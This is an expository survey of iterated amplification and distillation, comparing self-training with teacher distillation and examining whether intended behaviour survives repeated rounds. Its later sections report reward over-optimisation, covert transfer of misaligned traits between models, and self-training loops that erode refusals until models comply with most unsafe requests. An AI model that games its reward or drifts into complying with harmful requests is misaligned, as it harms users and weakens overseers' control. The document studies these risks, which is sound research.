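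A pretrained model also knows some groups' preferences better than others'. In Mahbub and colleagues' study, the self-labelled examples helped the model predict opinions in Turkey and Jordan, brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. The reply is therefore strongest for widely discussed preferences that a short instruction can identify, and weak for a private taste, a new product's requirements or a group that rarely appears in the training text.

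### Errors in human feedback

In RLHF, the language model learns from human ratings through a reward model, which makes errors of its own. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the reward models trained on human preferences agreed with new human choices 72–79% of the time. RLHF favors responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

Suppose a response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If quality and error have equal variance, selecting responses whose reward is two points above average raises quality by one point. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the gain is half a point. Training makes this worse by moving the model towards unfamiliar text, where errors are larger. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

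The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new human ratings of the updated model's responses and retrain the reward model, which adds cost and delay. Experiments on this process often simulate the human raters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, uses a much larger reward model in their place. This gives researchers a fixed standard for detecting over-optimisation, but it leaves out the mistakes that people make.

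Self-generated rewards have the same weakness. The vote-trained models that gave almost every problem the same answer had over-optimised agreement. A judge that scores each new response directly at least avoids the need for a reward model, which may have been trained on outdated responses. In Lee and colleagues' summary task, people preferred summaries from direct scoring 60% of the time over those from a reward model trained on the same judge's preferences, or 56% after correction for length.

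Human raters also miss errors and reward superficial qualities. For example, RLHF's win rate on summaries fell from 73% to 61% after a correction for differences in length. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. New ratings from the same people would have the same faults, and so may a model judge's if it learned its standards from similar ratings or from text by people with the same blind spots.

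Since people and models make different mistakes, combining their labels could work better than using either alone. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from pooling human and model labels for summaries. The combination beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human feedback alone, a difference within the margin of error. Choosing which questions people label looks more promising. For groups that the model represented poorly, Mahbub and colleagues collected human labels on the questions where its inferred values were least certain. These labels improved its predictions on other questions more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions did.

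## Direct comparisons with distillation from a larger teacher

Deep Cogito claimed that a student inherits its teacher's limits and that self-improvement scales better than copying a stronger model. Researchers have tested these claims more thoroughly than the ones about RLHF, but mostly using reinforcement learning instead of IDA. RLVR resembles an IDA loop with an answer key but has no separate amplification and distillation steps, so most of these experiments provide evidence about IDA only by analogy.

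### A teacher against reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The other received only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 samples generated with R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
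|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The voting scores suggest roughly how IDA might have performed. Even if a distillation step had captured the first copy's entire gain from voting, that copy's direct answers would have scored 12.6 points below the distilled student's.

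However, the two copies did not have equal resources. The student benefited from R1's reinforcement learning, which was done on a far larger model, but the comparison did not count the resources used for that training. Reinforcement learning also worked much better at the larger size, where it raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's 671B base model from 15.6% to 77.9% with no teacher.

DeepSeek also tried a loop much closer to IDA, modelled on AlphaGo. It divided answers into parts, searched among possible continuations using a value model (a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is), and trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. Search improved answers when DeepSeek used a pretrained value model, but repeated rounds did not keep improving the language model. Text allows exponentially more continuations than a board game, and limiting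 how many the search explored could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step. It lists the loop among its unsuccessful attempts and gives no scores, but cautions that the approach might still work.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a better-controlled comparison. Both methods start from the same 8B checkpoint, and the report gives the GPU hours each one used.

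| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. But the starting checkpoint had already been trained on responses from larger Qwen models, so neither result shows what an 8B model can do without a teacher. The GPU hours also cover only this last stage, not the teacher's training.

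Alibaba also says that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. Its evidence is that pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. Each increase corresponds to only one more problem solved.

Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation*, written for the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, replicates the distillation half of this result. Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on a teacher's responses to 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. Lu estimates that on-policy distillation was 9 to 30 times cheaper, depending on whether the developer has to pay for the teacher's responses.

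These figures apply only to the improvement from 60% to 70%. If the compute used to reach 60% is added to both routes, the saving falls to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. Lu also did not run the reinforcement learning used in the comparison, but took Alibaba's figure of 17,920 GPU hours and estimated that this is similar to the compute needed to fine-tune on two million prompts.

The teacher in this replication was the same size as the student. Lu used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better than the 32B model, although the cost estimates assume the 32B model. The teacher had to be better trained than the student but did not have to be larger.

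### A model's own answers against a teacher's

A few experiments include a simple form of self-distillation. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, had a 1.5B base model write 256 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned the model on up to eight correct solutions per problem. This amounts to one round of IDA with an answer key. They compared it with training the base model by reinforcement learning, and with fine-tuning the base model on correct solutions written by the reinforcement-trained model.

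| Training of the 1.5B model | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Its own correct solutions | 74.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Correct solutions by the reinforcement-learning copy | 80.5% | 74.2% |

Training the model on its own solutions raised its test score by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. Most of what it learned applied only to the problems it had practised on. Training it on solutions from another model of the same size and origin raised the score by 11.6 points. In a separate run, solutions from the 32B model QwQ raised the base model's test accuracy from 60% to 68%. That run used at most four solutions per problem instead of eight, so the comparison is inexact, but it does not suggest that a larger teacher is automatically better.

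Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produced good solutions that the base model did not have. Iteration could also explain the result. Reinforcement learning draws new solutions from the improved model after every update, much like a loop with many small rounds, whereas the self-distillation run drew all its solutions from the original model. Kim and colleagues did not run a second round from the self-distilled model, so their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. They did self-distill the copy trained by reinforcement learning, and its test score slipped from 74.8% to 74.4%.

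Two experiments by Thinking Machines help to show which half of a self-improvement loop, amplification or distillation, is harder. In the first, Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own samples without selecting or improving them, and its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. Each batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so training on it moves the model away from where it started. In the equation for one round, this is a loss from distillation with no gain from amplification to offset it.

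In the other experiment, Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's performance in fewer than ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Even training on a single mathematics prompt, which the student answered 5,120 times, brought it close to the teacher's score. Distillation therefore takes little compute once a better model exists, and most of the compute goes into finding that model. A self-improving model has to repeat that search in every round, which a student avoids if its teacher already exists.

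### Equal spending on samples

The larger teacher's advantage can disappear when the two sources of data cost the same. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, start from the fact that a model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to generate a token. If both models write solutions of similar length, then for the cost of S(large) solutions from the larger model a developer can get

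S(small) = S(large) × P(large)/P(small)

from the smaller one. A model one third the size therefore supplies three times as many solutions.

Suppose the larger model solves a problem 40% of the time and the smaller one 20%. Three attempts by the smaller model produce at least one correct solution 49% of the time, and 0.6 correct solutions on average, compared with 0.4 for one attempt by the larger model. If the smaller model succeeds only 10% of the time, its three attempts include a correct solution only 27% of the time, and one attempt by the larger model is the better choice. Three attempts by the smaller model produce more correct solutions on average than one by the larger model whenever the smaller model's success rate is more than a third of the larger one's.

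Bansal and colleagues tested this with the 9B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma2 on the MATH problems, using an answer key to discard wrong solutions. They drew three samples from the 9B model for each one from the 27B. The 9B model's data covered 11% more problems and contained 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem, but it also contained more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They trained three models on each set of data. The table gives the relative improvement in accuracy from using the 9B model's data instead of the 27B's.

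| Model in training | What the 9B model's data is to it | 3 samples against 1 | 30 samples against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | A teacher's solutions | +6.0% | +5.8% |
| Gemma2 9B | Its own solutions | +3.8% | +2.0% |
| Gemma2 27B | A weaker model's solutions | +5.8% | +4.3% |

The middle row reports the most direct test available of self-training against a larger teacher, and self-training did better by a small margin. At an accuracy of 40%, the relative gain of 3.8% is about 1.5 percentage points. With only 500 training problems, the relative gain grew to 11.4%. On easier school mathematics problems, it was 1.5% with the smaller budget and disappeared with the larger one, because repeated sampling had already solved most of the problems.

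The result depends on taking more samples from the smaller model and having an answer key to filter them. When Bansal and colleagues took the same number of samples from each model, the 27B model's data was better, which may explain why earlier studies favoured the larger teacher. The 27B model's data was also slightly better when they removed the answer key. Without filtering, more than 65% of the solutions from either Gemma2 model were wrong. Having a model judge the solutions cut this to about 25%, but the larger model's data was still better. Taking more samples does not raise the share that are correct, so the extra samples help only if the correct ones can be identified.

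Similar tests with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, were more favorable to the cheaper model. Flash cost one thirty-fifth as much per token, and at equal spending its solutions made better training data, even without an answer key. Its data also gave better results on instruction following. But both Gemini models served as outside teachers for Gemma students, so these tests compare two teachers and don't show whether a student could do without an outside teacher.

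DeepSeek's 32B experiment was run under very different conditions from the Gemma2 comparison, whose result it seems to contradict. The two Gemma2 models were close in ability, but the larger one took three times as much compute to sample. R1 was far better than the 32B model and took only slightly more compute to sample, because its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. With the compute R1 needs for one solution, the 32B model could write about 1.2 solutions of the same length. Sampling from a smaller model therefore saves much less compute when the larger teacher is a model like R1.

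All of these experiments stopped after one round of self-training. Yin and colleagues, who repeated self-distillation, argue that an outside teacher can pass on its errors and, unlike their own teacher, does not see a verified solution to the problem. These differences are a reason to expect self-distillation to do well, but only a comparison of both kinds of teacher on the same budget would show how much they matter.

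### Whether training without a teacher solves new problems

A model can become more accurate without becoming able to solve new problems, and researchers have long disputed whether this is what happens with RLVR. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, and ran similar before-and-after comparisons on code and problems with images. The trained models were right more often on the first attempt, but the models without RLVR caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

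Kim and colleagues show how both results can be true. Suppose a test has three problems. Model A solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while model B solves each half the time. A has the higher average accuracy, 60% against 50%. But with 256 attempts per problem, B is almost certain to solve all three, while A has only a 54% chance of solving the third.

RLVR tends to push a model towards A's profile. When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, that problem provides no training signal under GRPO, so easier problems determine the update. After training, Kim and colleagues' 1.5B model never solved 17% of the test problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts.

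With 256 attempts, the base models could reach some correct answers through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that the models could solve on a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR-trained model for 23 of 25.

Distillation from a larger teacher had a different effect. A 7B model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Kim and colleagues found the same with a 1.5B model distilled from R1, which solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts. Its base model solved 56.7% within 256 attempts and no more within 512.

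They argue that a teacher widens the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. To test this, they trained another student on QwQ's solutions to problems that the base model could already solve. This student was more accurate on the first attempt, but the base model caught up when given many attempts, as it did with RLVR-trained models. The result fits their explanation. However, R1's student learned from 800,000 samples and this one from at most 30,000, so the amount and variety of data may matter as much as whether the knowledge was new. They also call the comparison between RLVR and teacher distillation "apples-to-oranges", because RLVR works with what the model already has and a teacher adds something from outside.

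Later work disputes that RLVR is limited by its base model. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks and found problems that it could solve but its starting model could not, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds directly to Yue and colleagues, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues had presented their result as a finding about the methods of the time and did not settle whether much longer training would change it. They also found that drawing 32 answers per problem instead of eight raised pass@k slightly. Their evidence is best read as applying to fairly short training runs on the open models of early 2025.

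For IDA, the most useful number in the dispute may be the gap between what a base model can do and what training gets out of it. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on one base model, and each trained model's first-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. On the problems that make up this gap, the base model's samples already included correct answers that training failed to make reliable, so poor coverage was not the main obstacle. A loop that selected correct answers well enough would therefore have a lot to distil before it needed a teacher.

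### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student can outperform its teachers by learning from several of them and averaging out their errors. For example, if three teachers each answer two thirds of the questions in a subject correctly, and each is wrong about a different third, then two of the three are right on any question. A student that learns the mixture of their answers exactly and samples from it is right two thirds of the time, the same as each teacher, but it is right every time if it always gives its most probable answer.

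Zhang and colleagues called this effect "transcendence" in a 2024 paper of that name. They trained a model on the games of weak chess players and found that it could play better than any of those players when it favoured its most probable moves.

This works for the same reason as majority voting, and it likewise fails when the teachers share a mistake. With a single teacher, the gain is less impressive, because the teacher could often get the same gain by choosing its most probable answer.

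Checking a teacher's solutions against known answers is another way to keep a student from learning its teacher's errors. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the 27B model learned more from the 9B model's correct solutions than from its own. The 9B model's wrong solutions were excluded from the training data, so its average accuracy did not limit the 27B model.

A more speculative approach exaggerates what the teacher has learned. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) compares the teacher with a reference model, ideally the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning, and trains the student to go further in the same direction. With q for the teacher, q₀ for the reference and λ for the amount of exaggeration, the target probability of token a is

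target(a) ∝ q₀(a) · (q(a)/q₀(a))^λ

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary distillation. If there are two possible tokens and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the first from 20% to 40%, a λ of 1.5 sets a target of 52%. The method assumes that changes that helped the teacher will keep helping when the student takes them further. This is plausible for small steps, but the method would also exaggerate any flaws introduced by the teacher's training.

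The student can also keep training after distillation, and much of the evidence for self-improvement comes from models trained this way. Alibaba made its Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or fewer by distilling larger ones. Wu and colleagues improved these distilled models by training them on revisions, and Yin and colleagues improved them with a self-teacher. The gains show that distillation had not brought these students to their limit. However, the experiments tested self-training after distillation from a larger teacher, not as a replacement for it.

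In the main comparisons of large teachers with small students, the student scored lower than its teacher. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and its 32B student 72.6%. The distilled 8B Qwen3 model scored 74.4%, while the two larger models that served as teachers in Alibaba's pipeline scored 81.4% and 85.7%. These gaps may reflect the student's size rather than a limit set by the teacher, since a smaller network may be unable to hold everything the larger one has learned. Deep Cogito's comparison of its 70B model with two distilled Llama models does not separate these explanations either. A fairer test would use a student as large as its teacher. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such a student came within 0.6 points of its teacher, but the experiment included no further training that could have taken it past the teacher.

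### What a teacher costs, and models that have none

Distillation can take more compute than ordinary training once the teacher's own training is counted. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) predicts a student's performance in pretraining from its size, its training data and the quality of its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, when the teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. If a developer has to train a teacher to produce one student, ordinary training is usually the better use of compute. The paper also found that a teacher can be too strong for its student, so that a better teacher produces a worse student.

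Their laws do not cover post-training, but the same accounting applies to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Distillation saved 16,120 GPU hours on the 8B model. If it saved as much on each of the six smaller models that Alibaba distilled, the total would be about 97,000 GPU hours. A teacher built only for distillation would have to take fewer GPU hours than that to be worthwhile. Developers rarely build a teacher only for distillation, because they want the large model anyway.

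These comparisons give only a few points on the scaling curves needed to test Deep Cogito's claim. For small models with a strong teacher available, they favour distillation from the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning on small models needs enormous compute and may still not match distillation. It adds that going beyond human intelligence may need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

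The second conclusion reflects a limit that greater efficiency cannot remove, because the best model has no better model to copy. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model had no larger teacher in its family. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. Alibaba then taught its largest models to switch between long and short reasoning, using filtered reasoning examples that the models had written themselves. The smaller models learned from these larger ones. Self-improvement and teacher distillation were therefore successive stages of one process.

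Newer models combine the methods more closely. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* describes how Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each learned from several specialist models. Separate groups can train experts in subjects such as mathematics or code, and the final model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, with each expert weighted according to the prompt. The experts need not be larger than the student. Cursor, a programming software company, added self-distillation to reinforcement learning for its Composer 2.5 model, which started from the open model Kimi K2.5. A judging prompt with a list of common bugs helped the model find mistakes in its own attempts, and feedback on those mistakes guided its training.

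Even a leading model can learn from a weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses two copies of a 4B model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. It adds the difference between their predictions to an 8B model's own predictions and uses the result as the 8B model's teacher. A developer could therefore run the compute-intensive reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer what it learned to a larger one. Each training step took 20% longer than a step of ordinary distillation from the 4B model. A model can also learn from an earlier version of itself. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original version raised it to 83% without losing the new knowledge.

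All of these arrangements still need a source of improvement. The specialists and the 4B model improved through reinforcement learning, and an earlier version of a model can restore only the abilities that version had. For developers outside the leading laboratories, the strongest teachers also belong to other companies. Many providers' terms of use forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, and moves against unauthorised distillation in 2026 have made access to these teachers less dependable.

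## Whether intended behaviour survives repeated rounds

A model is usually called aligned when it tries to do what the people responsible for it intend. It can become more accurate while becoming less aligned, and a mathematics test would not show the loss of alignment. Deep Cogito introduced IDA in April 2025 as "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence", but its announcement contains only capability benchmarks, with no results on honesty or on refusing harmful requests. The results the company highlighted for v2 and v2.1 are also accuracy scores and token counts. Evidence for that description therefore has to come from the 2018 proposal, in which a person takes part, and from experiments on other models.

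### The argument as an induction

Christiano's argument works like a proof by induction. Suppose that X(k), the model after k rounds, is aligned with a person, H. A team made up of H and many copies of X(k) should then be aligned too, and more capable than X(k) alone. If distillation trains X(k+1) to behave as the team does, the next round starts from a stronger model that is still aligned:

X(k) aligned → Amplify(H, X(k)) aligned → X(k+1) aligned

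Christiano's plan is to use each aligned model to build one that is only slightly smarter, so that nobody has to align a very powerful system in a single step.

| Part of the argument | Assumption in the 2018 proposal | What remains when no person takes part |
|---|---|---|
| First model | It learns from H on tasks that H can do alone | Whatever earlier training left in the model |
| Amplification | H splits questions and combines answers as H intends, and sound parts make a sound whole | A vote, a check or the model's own score decides which answer is good |
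| Distillation | Training copies the team's behaviour and adds nothing harmful | The same assumption, but with no person's conduct to copy |
| Repetition | Each round loses little, or later rounds repair the loss | The same assumption, but the model that sets the standard also changes |

Removing the person, H, does the most damage to the amplification step, because the goal then has to come from the selector. A majority vote favours agreement and a software test favours code that passes, but neither measures whether an answer serves the user's intentions. The selected answers still come from a model that was aligned at the start of the round, which gives some protection. If the model refuses a harmful request in every sample, it will also refuse after a vote, but if it refuses less than half the time, a vote between refusing and complying makes refusals rarer. Written principles, as in Constitutional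 AI, can restore part of what H supplied.

Distillation may not preserve the intended behaviour even when a person (H) takes part in amplification. The trained model need not split questions the way H does. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because working through separate parts can be inefficient. It is a drawback for safety, however, because checking the steps taken by H and the model copies reveals little about how the trained model reaches its answers.

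### How small losses add up

Suppose a model starts out behaving as intended in every situation, and each round permanently removes this behaviour from 1% of the situations where it remains. After 50 rounds, the model would behave as intended in about 61% of situations (0.99⁵⁰).

Errors don't have to multiply like this. If the same difficult 1% of situations causes every failure, the share of intended behaviour stays at 99%. If each round also repairs a tenth of the faulty behaviour, the share settles near 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. But drift can be faster than in the simple calculation, because a fault in one round can corrupt the next round's targets. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and each round multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 1.1, the rate is 1.1% after one round, an increase few tests would detect, and 54% after 50 rounds.

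In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, challenged Christiano on this point. He accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but asked how quickly that guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. A copy that was slightly less clever than the person might be harmless, but one that merely passed for the person under inspection could differ in any way the inspectors couldn't detect. Yudkowsky also argued that exact imitation would require an AI so powerful that developers would already need a way to align it.

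Christiano replied that the scheme does not need exact imitation, and that the model may make many mistakes provided that no step introduces optimisation for a harmful goal. He hoped to detect such optimisation by having a more capable overseer examine the model's internal workings, which he considered a hard and unsolved problem. Possible approaches in his collected essays on the scheme include "Reliability amplification" and "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance".

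Reliability amplification combines several copies of a model into a group that fails less often than any one copy. If three copies fail independently, each 1% of the time, their majority vote fails about 0.03% of the time. At that rate, 98.5% of the intended behaviour survives 50 rounds. But copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs, so the real benefit would be smaller.

### Whether people can judge a task in parts

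Yudkowsky's other main objection was that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. If many people each spend a day on a fragment of a design and none of them understands all of it, their good intentions cannot prevent the finished design from doing harm. Christiano agreed that good parts alone don't guarantee a good whole, but he argued that if the parts aren't pursuing a harmful goal, it should be possible to combine them without creating one. He thought their disagreement was largely about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and that experiments could help settle it.

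The research non-profit Ought ran some of these experiments with people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), each participant judged one step of a short argument for a claim about a film review, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims because a step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. In longer arguments, such disagreements have more chances to affect the result. OpenAI left people out of its 2018 experiments because using them "introduces complications".

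Some arguments can mislead even careful judges, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 after experiments in which people debated opposing answers in front of a judge. Suppose a debater claims a very large number is prime, divides its possible factors into a million ranges, and asserts that each range contains no actual factor. An opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime but be unable to factor it. At least one of the million assertions must be false, but neither the opponent nor the judge can find it, and each looks plausible by itself. H could face the same difficulty when combining many answers from X.

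Amplification may give models less reason to hide a flaw than debate does. Christiano and colleagues point out that independent copies answer the subquestions, whereas a debater has a position to defend. This helps only while the copies are aligned, which the induction is supposed to guarantee. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers another partial answer. One model breaks a claim into parts and another gives each part a probability, so the second can express doubt without locating the flaw. The paper's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

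### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The distillation step relies on the student learning only what its training data appears to teach. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can also pick up traits of its teacher that are not apparent in the data. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. Training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to about 60%. Students also picked up misaligned behaviour from the numbers, code or reasoning of a misaligned teacher.

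The theory behind the result assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and that starting point. For a small δ, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each weight. One gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference between their outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between that change and δ is

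η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, even when the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. The argument covers only one small step, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes. Another explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that the student learns the shift in internal activity that the teacher's trait produces.

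Later experiments reproduced the effect, but their results differed on how robust it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. Training it on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves raised this to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test used no system prompt. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

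But LoRA isn't always necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a model with 160 million parameters when they trained all its weights. They also measured how much the effect depends on the relationship between teacher and student. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every student in the control group, and the median increase in probability in those cases. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models.

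| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

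Shared weights are therefore not essential for transfer, but transfer is far stronger with them. It also occurs when the student writes the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) started a misaligned teacher and its student from the same model, then trained the student with on-policy distillation on harmless prompts. Misalignment still passed to the student, more strongly than when the student trained on text written by the teacher.

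A self-distillation loop almost perfectly meets the condition for strong transfer, because the teacher and student share their weights or differ by only a few rounds of training. The teacher that Cloud and colleagues instructed to love owls was the student model with an extra prompt, and many forms of self-distillation use the same arrangement. If an amplification prompt made the model more flattering, for example, some of that flattery could pass to the student through correct mathematical solutions that showed no sign of it, so checking the answers would not remove it. Distillation from an unrelated larger model looks safer on this point, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can cross between models when the training questions cover many subjects.

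Good traits can pass to the student in the same way. Askin and colleagues restored alignment in misaligned models by distilling from an aligned teacher or by training on aligned answers, even when those answers came from a different subject or kind of task. This supports the induction as long as the teacher stays aligned. Developers can also suppress the transfer of a trait by limiting how far training moves the model along an internal direction linked to that trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that this worked with little loss of performance, but it requires knowing which trait to monitor.

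Most of these experiments involve a single round of distillation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggests further research on whether such traits persist over many rounds.

### Safety over rounds of self-training

Few studies have followed a model's safety over repeated training on its own output. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after several kinds of self-training, and all the models trained on self-generated data became less safe. In one kind, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. The researchers then ran Absolute-Zero on two models for 200 steps, and the share of safe responses to harmful requests, measured every ten steps, clearly trended downward.

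These Absolute-Zero models started from base versions that had not had the usual safety training of a chat model, so the decline may differ in size in finished assistants. Earlier researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also weaken refusals, so such a decline is not unique to self-training.

In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, which involved amplification alone, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, but a distillation step that used the agent with its notes as the teacher could train this weakness into the model.

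*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, reports the largest drift. They chose 20 harmful requests that their models answered safely or refused. At each step, the teacher was the current model with a short, harmless cue added to the request, such as "Excellent". The student learned to behave the same way without the cue, and the updated model served as both teacher and student in the next step. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. The table gives the share of these requests that each model complied with.

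| Training requests and cue | Text written by | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful requests, "Excellent" | Teacher | 97% | 94% |
| Harmful requests, friendly feedback from a simulated user | Teacher | Up to 64% | – |
| Harmful requests, friendly feedback from a simulated user | Student | Up to 55% | – |
| Selected harmless requests, "Excellent" | Teacher | 83% | 70% |
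| Selected harmless requests, "Excellent" | Student | 53% | 70% |

The simulated user accepted refusals and even praised them. Adding the cue "Excellent" to the original models' prompts did not make them more compliant, so a safety test of the first teacher would have given false reassurance. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such drift. Larger Qwen models changed more, and compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

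Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesise that each update slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect, and that later updates amplify the change.

Their figures are close to a worst case. The researchers reported results from the stage of training with the highest compliance on a validation set, after excluding models that often produced nonsense. The harmless requests in the table came from a search for ones that would cause misalignment, whereas randomly generated harmless requests caused none. The cues also did not improve the answers, so this was repeated self-distillation without useful amplification. The study shows that safe starting answers and a harmless teacher prompt do not guarantee a safe result, but it does not show that a typical mathematics loop will drift.

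A study closer to ordinary IDA found no clear change. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on mathematical solutions that it had written and filtered. A test with ten harmful prompts suggested that refusals had fallen by ten percentage points, but the finding did not hold up with 50. Three repetitions gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. *Phantom Gains* concludes only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. A change within that limit could still become large over a longer loop. If refusals started near 100% and fell by 11% every three rounds, only about 14% would remain after 50 rounds.

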